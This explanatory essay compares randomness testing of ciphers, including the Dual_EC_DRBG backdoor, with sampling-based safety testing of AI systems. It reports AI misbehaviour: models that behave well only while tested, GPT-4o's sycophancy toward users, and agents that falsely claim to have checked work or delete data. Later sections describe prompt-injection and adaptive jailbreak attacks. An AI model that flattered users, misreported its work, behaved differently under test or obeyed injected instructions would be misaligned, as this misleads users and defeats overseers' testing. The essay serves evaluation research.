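# Does testing AI systems on realistic inputs prove more than testing ciphers?

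## How ciphers are tested and why AI systems are compared with them

Before releasing AI systems, developers test them on a set of inputs and count how often they fail. Researchers disagree about how much a good result proves. Some point to cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, where a cipher can pass every routine test and still give no protection. Others reply that many AI failures happen without anyone trying to cause them, so a fair sample of ordinary use can show how common they are. Judging this dispute requires knowing what cryptographers test, how little they conclude from the results, and what they rely on instead.

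### What a statistical test checks

A cipher scrambles a readable message using a key, a secret number that sender and receiver share. It has to hide the message from anyone who lacks the key, and cryptographers assume that person knows everything else, including the cipher's full design. Many ciphers generate a long stream of bits from the key and add it to the message bit by bit. An outsider who can predict the stream can subtract it and read the message. Much of the testing therefore concerns pseudorandom number generators, algorithms that stretch a short secret value (the seed) into a long stream of bits that should look like coin flips.

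A statistical test of a cipher checks whether its output looks random, without trying to break the cipher. The best-known collection of such tests is Special Publication 800-22, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2000. The revised edition, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), describes 15 tests. The simplest counts each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, adds them up, and divides the absolute value of the sum by the square root of the number of bits. For truly random bits, the result exceeds about 2.58 only once in a hundred times. In a stream of a million bits, that limit corresponds to a surplus of about 2,580 ones or zeros. A stream beyond the limit fails "at the 1% significance level", the level that Rukhin and colleagues use in their examples. The stream 010101… passes this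 test perfectly but fails another that counts unbroken runs of equal bits. Other tests look for periodic patterns or for short templates that recur too often.

Rukhin and colleagues offer the tests as a possible first step and write that statistical testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", in which experts try to break a cipher using knowledge of its design. No finite set of tests is complete, because there are infinitely many possible tests. The tester can fix in advance the chance of rejecting a good generator, here 1%, but the chance of accepting a bad one has no fixed value because it depends on how the stream departs from randomness, which it can do in infinitely many ways.

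A random sequence passes a test at the 1% level 99% of the time. The probability that a sequence which passed is random is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often non-random sequences pass. Rukhin and colleagues obscure this difference in the NIST document when they write that a tester would consider a sequence that passes at this level random "with a confidence of 99%".

Insecure generators often pass statistical tests. In *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2022) examined the "reference generators" that NIST printed in an appendix to its own test suite. He found that none are secure, although many pass. In one, each 512-bit block is the square of the previous block modulo a fixed prime, so anyone who sees one block can compute the next. In another, which uses cubes, one byte of each block repeats 16 blocks later. Statistical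 tests should be able to detect this pattern, but the suite misses it. Saarinen adds that standard cryptographic algorithms pass the tests even when they run without a secret seed, which lets anyone reproduce their output. He urged NIST to withdraw SP 800-22. NIST had announced in January 2022 that it would revise the document, although its own validation programmes no longer used the suite.

Tests also miss some flaws because they allow for bad luck. A good generator may fail 1% of the time, so a tester has to accept one that fails 1% of the time because of a flaw. *On the Design of LIL Tests for (Pseudo) Random Generators* (2014) gives the example of a generator that mostly emits random-looking strings but, with exactly the permitted probability, emits strings consisting mainly of zeros. It counts as good under the NIST criteria.

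### The case of Dual_EC_DRBG

Anyone who reads the design of the squaring generator can see its flaw. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied and NIST standardised in June 2006, had a weakness that only one party could exploit.

The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to obtain a third. Repeated addition lets one multiply a point by a whole number. Computing kQ from the number k and the point Q is quick, whereas nobody knows a feasible way on ordinary computers to recover k from Q and kQ on the curves that the standard uses. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator holds a secret number s. In each round it does the following:

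1. It replaces s with the x-coordinate of the point sP.
2. Using the new s, it computes the point sQ and outputs the last 240 bits of that point's 256-bit x-coordinate.

Because of how the curve is built, P = eQ for some number e. A stranger cannot find e, but whoever chose the two points could have started from e and computed one point from the other. Given 240 bits of output, that person tries all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. About half of them give a point on the curve, and one of these points is sQ. Multiplying it by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. The holder of e can use a few more bits of output to identify the right candidate and then compute all the generator's later output.

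Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack at a conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They did not know e, so they could not run the attack against the official constants. Instead, they replaced Q with a point they had constructed, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output was enough to identify the internal state. They were careful not to allege that anyone had planted the weakness on purpose. They objected that the standard did not include the origin of Q, so outsiders could not tell whether its designer knew e.

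NIST kept the Dual_EC_DRBG generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the *New York Times* reported in September 2013 that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. NIST's own records showed the generator in dozens of commercial software libraries. NIST then withdrew its recommendation on the grounds that the standard had not described where the default points came from (quoted in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, 2016).

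The output of Dual_EC_DRBG had a small statistical bias, which Mui, Tang and Walsh (2025) explain in *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator*, a student project at MIT. For a random block of 240 bits, an average of 65,536 points on the curve have an x-coordinate ending in those bits, while for a block from the generator the average is 65,537, because one such point must exist. The spread around these averages is 256, so reliably distinguishing the generator's output from random bits takes about a million blocks. Cryptographers had noticed the bias in 2006, and an early version of the check distinguished the two with 54.9% accuracy after two and a half hours of computing, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Bruce Schneier wrote that the flaw was a cause for concern but too small to make the algorithm unusable.

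The bias was separate from the back door. Mui and colleagues built a variant that alternates between two related curves, which removes the bias but leaves the back door. They also proved, under stated assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can tell the variant's output from random bits without the secret number. Running more statistical tests doesn't help against such a generator. Experts caught the original back door by reading the specification and asking where a constant had come from.

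### What gives confidence in a cipher

Cryptographers define security in a way that explains why testing output falls short. Let D be any efficient algorithm that reads a stream of bits and answers 1 or 0. Write G for the generator's stream and R for a truly random one. The generator is secure if, for every such D, the difference

|Pr[D(G) = 1] − Pr[D(R) = 1]|

is negligible. The NIST suite supplies 15 particular choices of D, fixed in advance and known to the designer. The definition also covers the algorithm that somebody will write next year after studying the design, and no finite run of tests can speak for that one.

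Confidence in a cipher comes partly from failed attempts to break it. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used block cipher, and Rimoldi (2010), in *Do AES encryptions act randomly?*, attributes trust in it to ten years of extensive cryptanalysis without a break of the full cipher. Such a record can end, as it did for SHA-1, a cryptographic function that NIST standardised in 1995 and cryptanalysts broke in 2005.

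Trust in a generator also rests on mathematical proof. Saarinen writes that designers usually show that any method of breaking the new generator would also break a well-studied algorithm such as AES. This shows that the generator is as safe as AES, but it doesn't prove that AES is safe, and people trust AES because they have failed to break it. Other proofs rest on the difficulty of a mathematical problem. Blum-Blum-Shub, one of the NIST reference generators, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a sufficiently large quantum computer would break it.

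Dual_EC_DRBG appeared to have such a proof. Its proponents claimed that breaking it required recovering k from Q and kQ. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, pointed out that only an informal discussion supported this claim, and their attack, which exploited the bias, did not involve recovering k. The back door shows a subtler problem with assumptions. Recovering e is hard for everyone except a person who chose e before computing the points, and the hardness assumption did not account for that person.

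### Weighing a test result

Likelihood ratios can quantify the difference, as evidence, between a passed statistical test and ten years of failed cryptanalysis. The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of that result if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is safe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

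The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that zero means the result tells us nothing and the weights of independent results add up. Alan Turing and his colleagues, breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, measured it in bans, one ban being the weight that multiplies the odds by ten. In practice they worked with the deciban, a tenth of that, so that

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio).

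I. J. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant and later made the theory public, thought a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can feel directly.

Take a single test at the 1% level. A sound generator passes 99% of the time. What a pass is worth depends entirely on how often a weak one passes:

| Chance that a weak generator passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Weight of evidence |
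|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.00 | 0 decibans |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.4 decibans |
| 50% | 1.98 | 3 decibans |
| 1% | 99 | 20 decibans |

The last row describes a generator with exactly the defect the test was built to find. The top rows are more realistic for the weak generators that matter in practice, because a designer can download the NIST software and adjust his algorithm until it passes. The weak designs that reach an evaluator are therefore mostly ones that pass. A long list of passed tests doesn't make up for this, because fifteen results of zero decibans still sum to zero. A failure is far more informative. If half of all weak generators fail a given test and only 1% of sound ones do, a failure is 17 decibans of evidence against the generator, so the tests remain useful for rejecting bad designs.

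The 99% applies to a single test, not to the whole suite, in which several tests split into many sub-tests. According to *Statistical testing of random number generators and their improvement using randomness extraction* (2024), truly random data have about an 80% chance of failing at least one of them. A sound generator therefore passes them all only about one time in five. If weak generators do so equally often, the ratio is again 1. If someone has tuned a weak generator to pass every time, a full pass is 7 decibans of evidence that the generator is weak.

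If the assumptions of Mui and colleagues hold, the output of their variant of Dual_EC_DRBG has almost the same chance as random bits of passing any efficient test that does not use the secret number.

Failed cryptanalysis is stronger evidence because a weak cipher would probably not have survived it. Suppose that ten years of expert attack expose nine out of ten weak ciphers. A sound cipher is then ten times as likely to survive as a weak one, so survival gives 10 decibans of evidence that a cipher is sound. Nobody has measured the nine in ten, and it surely varies with how many experts tried to break the cipher. But attackers choose their methods after seeing the design, which is why a weak cipher is less likely to survive than a sound one.

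### The comparison with AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied this way of thinking to AI systems. The main statement of it is *AI safety mindset*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped to start. It recommends that designers of AI systems assume that every scheme is flawed, including their own next idea, until it has survived a sustained attack. The essay quotes Schneier: "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." According to a longer passage in the essay, the only way to show that others cannot break an algorithm either is to let the best cryptographers analyse it for years. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, once overestimated a cipher of his own. As a student he devised one that added a simple pseudorandom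 stream to the message, and he believed that no intelligence agency could crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

Yudkowsky argues that the comparison with ciphers holds even when nobody is attacking the AI, because a powerful AI system searches for whatever scores highest on its objective, and that search can find solutions its designers never considered, much as an attacker finds holes. His colleague Nate Soares has developed this idea in an account of searches for loopholes. The essay gives the example of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. The AI could meet that goal much better by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, at which point a mass of apparently random data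 compresses to almost nothing.

The essay also argues that how often a failure occurs hardly matters, because a crash under any conditions shows that something in the design is wrong. If NASA engineers learned that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it, however unlikely the alignment.

Yudkowsky does not claim the analogy is exact. He grants that an AI system, unlike a codebreaker, should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but he calls that a large "if". An unnamed commenter on a companion page, Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, objected that "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result one can hope for with a cipher, whereas in most other fields, including the effort to give AI systems the right goals, "we can say much more". The commenter did not say what the additional evidence would be.

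The disputed claim is that random sampling gives AI testers evidence that cryptographers lack. An AI system in ordinary use receives a mix of inputs, each in the proportion in which it occurs, called its natural distribution. Many of its failures, such as an invented legal citation or a wrong dose in a medical answer, happen to people who were not looking for them. A tester can estimate how often to expect such accidents by running the system on a random sample from that mix and counting the failures (natural-distribution testing). This gives an estimate of the failure rate, the share of such inputs on which the system fails. The same figure would be worthless for a cipher, because the attacker picks the input and does not care how rare it is in normal traffic. An AI system that fails often would be unlikely to get through a large sample without a failure, so a clean result has a likelihood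 ratio well above 1, which can be calculated from the sample size. On this view, adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which means searching on purpose for inputs that make a system fail, would still be useful but would not be the only evidence that counts.

Critics of the claim raise two objections. First, AI systems also have hostile users, who play the same role as codebreakers by choosing inputs to make the system fail. Second, the model itself may be the adversary, behaving well because it is being tested and differently when it is not.

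## The case that sampling realistic inputs gives real evidence

The case for natural-distribution testing is that a system that often fails by accident is unlikely to get through a large random sample without failing. For example, a chatbot may praise a bad business plan because the user seems fond of it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running programs and using other tools, may report that it checked its work when it did not, or delete a folder that it mistook for clutter. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that leak API keys (the passwords that programs use to identify themselves), delete important databases or install malicious software.

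If a system fails on 12 of 30,000 sampled inputs, the estimated failure rate is one in 2,500, and the usual 95% interval runs from about one in 4,800 to one in 1,400. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on whether the system later handles a million conversations or a billion. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside, which is a large advantage with neural networks because engineers only partly understand how they work.

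### What the sample needs

The argument holds under three conditions. The tester has to draw inputs that are representative of real use, the grader (a person or a program) has to recognise failures, and the system has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the mix of test inputs matters. Suppose a system fails on only one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up most of real use. The system passes the test, then fails most of the time after release. Without some link between the test inputs and those in real use, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

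Many published safety benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, because their designers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Passing AdvBench therefore gives no direct evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI comes closer to the real mix of inputs with deployment simulation, which replays earlier conversations with a new model before its release.

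The requirement that the system behave normally during the test is just as strict. A system that recognises the test and behaves perfectly throughout will produce a clean result whether or not it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

### The weight of a clean sample

Take a failure that an unsafe system would commit on one ordinary input in 10,000. Its chance of getting through one input without failing is 0.9999, and its chance of getting through 30,000 independent inputs is

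0.9999^30,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05.

Kaur calculates that 29,956 inputs is the smallest sample that keeps the unsafe system's chance of passing below 5%. A system that never fails in this way is certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio of a clean sample is 1 divided by 0.05, or about 20 to 1, which is 13 decibans of evidence for safety.

The ratio of 20 assumes that the safe system never fails. Usually the realistic alternative is a system that fails less often, and the evidence shrinks as the two rates approach each other. The table keeps the unsafe system at one failure in 10,000 and varies the safe one:

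| Failure rate of the safe system | Its chance of 30,000 clean inputs | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 13.0 decibans |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 15 | 11.7 decibans |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 4.5 | 6.5 decibans |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1 | 0 decibans |

When failure rates are small, a clean sample of n inputs provides roughly 4.3 × n × (unsafe rate − safe rate) decibans of evidence. This grows in proportion to n, so ten clean samples of 30,000 provide ten times as much evidence as one. But for a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, 30,000 clean inputs provide only about a tenth of a deciban.

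Sampling also changes what a single failure means. One practical attack is enough to reject a cipher. But suppose that an unsafe AI system fails on 1% of inputs and an acceptable one on 0.5%, and that a tester runs 520 inputs, the size of AdvBench. The unsafe system should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times. By Kaur's figures, a clean result is 11.4 decibans of evidence that the system is the acceptable one. A single failure is still 8.3 decibans of evidence for the same conclusion, because one failure in 520 fits the lower rate much better. Kaur's introduction describes this as a clean result outweighing an observed failure, which is misleading because, as the paper later notes, one failure at such rates is also evidence of safety.

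### The rule of three

A tester with a clean sample can also turn the calculation round and ask which failure rates the result makes implausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that still gives a clean sample a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

or, taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

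By the rule of three, after n inputs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is about one in 174 after 520 inputs without a failure, and about one in 10,000 after 30,000. The rule is usually credited to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Doctors face the same problem with surgical complications that have not happened yet, as do engineers certifying parts that have never failed.

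The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate is above 3/n, fewer than 5% of samples of size n will contain no failures. It is a mistake to read the 95% as the chance that this particular system is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test. Readers of the NIST document could easily make the same mistake about sequences that pass.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI agents that uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations, points out that the rule assumes the tester fixes n in advance and the mix of tasks stays the same. A tester who starts again after every failure will eventually get a run of 30,000 clean inputs, even from a system that fails once in 10,000. On average, this takes about 190,000 inputs. Li and colleagues designed a procedure for developers who want to watch the results as they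 arrive. It calculates an upper limit after each input so that, with high probability, all the limits hold at once. A developer can then stop as soon as the limit falls below a chosen threshold without invalidating the guarantee.

The rule also assumes the inputs are independent. Conversations with 1,200 people, 25 from each, contain less information than conversations with 30,000 different people, though both samples total 30,000. Kaur applies the standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of inputs in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 conversations count as about 8,800, and the upper limit rises to roughly one in 2,900. Kaur calls this a first approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

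Testers also have to be clear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of responses that were worse than a refusal. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the card leaves out the rate that matters to them, which is the share of responses that are bad.

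### Where the difference from ciphers comes from

A weak cipher can be almost as likely as a sound one to pass a statistical test, so a pass gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, compared with 20 for the clean AI sample. Realistic inputs do not explain the difference, because encrypting a random sample of real correspondence would not make the cipher's result stronger evidence.

The difference comes from what "unsafe" means. In the AI calculation, a system is unsafe if it fails at a certain rate p on the inputs the tester samples from, so its chance of passing n tests is (1 − p)^n, which becomes small as n grows. A cipher is unsafe if somebody who knows its design can find any way to read the messages. This has no fixed connection with how random the output looks, so an unsafe cipher's chance of passing a randomness test can stay close to 100% however long the test runs.

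The advantage disappears when a tester asks whether any input can make an AI system fail, which is the question asked about ciphers. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a certain harmful output in response to some request with the hypothesis that it cannot. If the requests that produce the output are rare enough, a sample without it is almost as likely under either hypothesis, and the ratio is again about 1. Random sampling therefore supports claims about how often an AI system fails in ordinary use, but it gives very little support to the claim that no input can make the system fail.

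### Pope and Shah on the missing adversary

Quintin Pope, who studies how values form in people and AI systems, has argued against treating AI as a security problem. In 2023 he replied to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity, a risk Pope put at around 5%. Pope wrote that intuitions from computer security do not carry over to most other fields, and he saw no reason to expect them to carry over to alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. He also wrote that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

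Pope's main reason is that attackers adapt to a security defence, whereas a training algorithm does not change to defeat a training method. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will therefore soon block almost none, but Pope thought that a training method which gave AI systems acceptable values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution. When a commenter suggested that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system is "thinking back", Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back and are not adversaries. His 99% is a share of the systems that a training method produces, whereas a failure rate is a share of the inputs to one system. His argument supports the case for sampling by giving a reason to think there is no attacker, but he did not make the statistical argument himself.

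Pope also argued that one input that causes disastrous behaviour does not prove that a system has bad values. Extreme pain or starvation could make anyone act badly, he said, but that does not show that everyone has bad values. He thought it mattered more whether a system steers towards or away from situations that would corrupt it. Yudkowsky's example of a space probe supports the opposite view, because its engineers would fix a crash however unlikely the conditions that caused it.

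Pope conceded that some users choose inputs to make a model misbehave, and that ChatGPT quickly failed against a clever prompter even though it behaved as intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations. He also accepted that a misaligned AI, if someone created one, would be "thinking back", and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. He denied only that this possibility makes present work on AI values adversarial. But a sample without failures is strong evidence only if the model behaves the same when it is not being tested, and we cannot tell that from the sample alone.

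Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), took a related position in the comments on Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). Pace argued that AI researchers aim to build systems that search for solutions far more powerfully than humanity can. He compared a badly built AI to a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them from the engineers until it can collapse. Shah agreed that such an adversary would make security necessary, but he preferred to build systems that try to do what people want, so that no adversary arises.

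Shah expected that any plan for powerful AI would still need some security-like thought. For example, developers might rely on a tool that detects adversarial behaviour before it develops. They would need great confidence in that tool, even though nothing would be working to defeat it. The danger would be a random failure that let an adversary arise, after which correction would become hard. Developers therefore needed "very low rates of failure—but in the absence of adversarial optimization". Shah did not propose random sampling as the way to establish those rates or put a number on "very low". He added that his whole comment assumed gradual progress in AI and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary but does not think it will be easy.

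*Extreme Security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who discuss alignment often argue against an imaginary supervillain who designs the AI to pass their checks. According to the essay, anyone who claims that a check will fail should show that the training process would produce such a mind. The essay also acknowledges that arguments of this kind are fragile, because nobody knows when or how very capable AI will arrive.

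A commenter on the essay replied, in effect, that selection can make test results misleading even without an adversary. If sound systems are much rarer than flawed ones that happen to pass every check, most of the systems that pass will be flawed. For example, suppose developers train 1,000 candidates, of which one never fails and 999 fail on one input in 10,000. The sound candidate and about 50 of the others would pass a test of 30,000 inputs. The likelihood ratio is still 20, but the odds that a candidate which passed is sound are only about 1 to 50.

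### Failures that nobody is counting

Sampling counts only the failures that the grader recognises. If the grader in the earlier calculation catches half of them, an unsafe system passes all 30,000 inputs 22% of the time, and the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 4.5. If the grader catches none, the ratio is 1, as it was for the cipher.

Statistical methods for unknown failures have the same limit. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. They build on a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, which uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 30,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation brings a new kind is about 12 in 30,000. Their procedure needs one function to decide whether an output contains a failure and another to decide whether the failure is new. It can therefore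 warn of new kinds of failure that the first function can detect, but it doesn't count failures that this function scores as normal behaviour.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic even though nobody had attacked it. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company had run and their results.

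Offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of real users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, but this failure could occur without one. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers who had long conversations with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

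Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers (Willison, 2025). The newsletter Interconnects estimated that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and said that relying on qualitative judgement against so many good scores "feels risky".

The A/B test came closest to sampling the natural distribution, since real users brought their own questions, but its grading was weak. OpenAI judged the results by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added the thumbs ratings to the reward signals used to train the update. A sycophantic model may therefore have been more likely than a balanced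 one to do well. If, to use invented figures, a sycophantic update wins 80% of such tests and a balanced one 50%, a win is 2 decibans of evidence that the update is sycophantic, so a good result on realistic inputs can count against a system.

The right grader might have caught the flattery in a small sample, whereas a larger sample alone would not have solved the problem. OpenAI published no figure for how often the model flattered people. If the model did so in one conversation in 20, a random sample of 60 conversations would include at least one example of flattery 95% of the time.

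Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said it would expand its evaluations to find problems beyond sycophancy, but it can't count a problem until it recognises it. People who read conversations without a checklist may notice a failure that has no name yet, as some of the expert testers partly did. They didn't measure how often it occurred, and OpenAI gave their impression less weight than the numbers.

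## The case that hostile users bring back the cipher standard

Ordinary users can learn roughly what to expect from a failure rate, but a hostile user does not draw his inputs from the mix that the tester sampled. If one input in a billion defeats the system and he can find it, he will send it every time, so its rarity affects only how hard he has to look.

### A bug that random inputs almost never set off

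OpenSSL is a software library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. Version 0.9.8g occasionally got a multiplication wrong. A message on the developers' mailing list reported the bug in 2007, and people regarded it as minor. *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack* (Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues, 2012) showed that attackers could use the bug to recover a server's private key, the secret number that protects its encrypted connections.

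Brumley and colleagues calculated that a multiplication of random numbers triggers the bug with a probability below 10 × 2^(−29), or about one in 54 million. OpenSSL's developers tested their code with random numbers, and the bug appeared too rarely for such tests to catch it. A tester who ran 30,000 random multiplications would have had at least a 99.94% chance of seeing no error, so a clean result would have provided about 0.002 decibans of evidence. (One connection takes a few thousand multiplications, so the share of connections that go wrong is higher, though still small.) Brumley and colleagues also give a pattern for the leading digits of the two numbers that should produce a wrong answer whatever the remaining digits are. The failure rate per multiplication is therefore below one in 54 million for random inputs, but close to 100% for inputs chosen by someone who has studied the code.

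To steal the key, the attacker exploits the fact that the server uses the same secret number k for many connections. Each visitor sends a point on an elliptic curve, and the server multiplies it by k, working through the digits of k in order. The attack recovers those digits one at a time:

1. The attacker guesses the next digit and searches on his own computer for a point that will set off the bug only if the guess is right.
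2. He connects to the server with that point. If the bug occurs, the two sides compute different session keys and the connection fails.
3. A failed connection confirms the guess. A successful one rules it out, and he tries another digit.

The attacker typically needed around 100 million trials to find one suitable point, but he ran them on his own machine. The server received only the connections, and after an average of 633 of them he had the whole key. The bug's rarity only added to his computing time.

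Brumley and colleagues also showed how a developer could have caught the mistake. They used a program that checks mathematical claims about code to try to prove that the faulty procedure gives correct answers, and the proof failed at the step where the procedure goes wrong. OpenSSL's programmers had faithfully implemented a flawed design. Examining the design exposed the flaw that random inputs had missed, as it did with Dual_EC_DRBG.

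### Attackers who only retry

Few attackers could devise anything so ingenious, but anyone can keep trying. One common attack on AI agents is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that someone else's agent will obey them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable public model at its release, resisted such attacks 99.79% of the time in an internal test, up from 96.23%.

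If every attempt had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.9979^n for Astra:

| Attempts | At 99.79% resistance | At 96.23% resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 2% | 32% |
| 100 | 19% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | almost 100% |

An attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of succeeding against Astra, compared with 18 at the older rate. That is an improvement, but a determined person can make that many attempts.

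The calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. The 99.79% is an average over many different attacks. If one attack in 476 always worked and the others never did, the average would be the same, but repeating a failed attack would be useless, and someone who always sent the same message would have a 0.21% chance of ever succeeding. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, should do better than the figures in the table. The test attacks also came from OpenAI's GPT-Red programme, which uses an automated attacker both to train and to test the models, so Astra may do worse against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

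Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran an outside evaluation with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts had been independent and had succeeded at OpenAI's internal rate, the figure for Astra would have been about 3%, which is too low. If the older internal figure of 96.23% belongs to Sol, the same calculation gives 44%, which is too high. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain the mismatch, but it still shows that success rates over many attempts need to be measured directly because converting them from an average per query is unsafe.

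OpenAI measures how well its models withstand repeated jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get a model to give help it should refuse. Its automated attackers converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, even though it had kept these attackers out of Astra's training. Unlike an average, results in this form show how much an attacker gains by persisting, but they cover only the attackers that OpenAI used.

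### Attackers who adapt to the defence

OpenAI's other jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. On the prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused unsafe help 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. On those about cyberattacks the figures were 59.0% and 91.5%. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores do not represent real traffic, because the attackers were aiming at those models. The same caution applies to Astra in reverse, since nobody wrote the prompts to defeat Astra. Half of them came from an attacker that had supplied none of its training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise its sparring partner. But they were still attacks aimed at other models. (OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards that surround the model in its products, such as programs that screen conversations.)

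In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection hold up when attackers adapt to them. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Researchers usually test such defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attackers designed without the specific defence in mind. The team followed each paper's test procedure, chose the kind of attacker it thought most likely to succeed, and gave that attacker plenty of computing power to adjust to the defence.

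Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the automatic grader. For two defences against prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also held an online competition with over 500 participants. When the team compared these human attackers with fixed attacks, the humans succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks in none.

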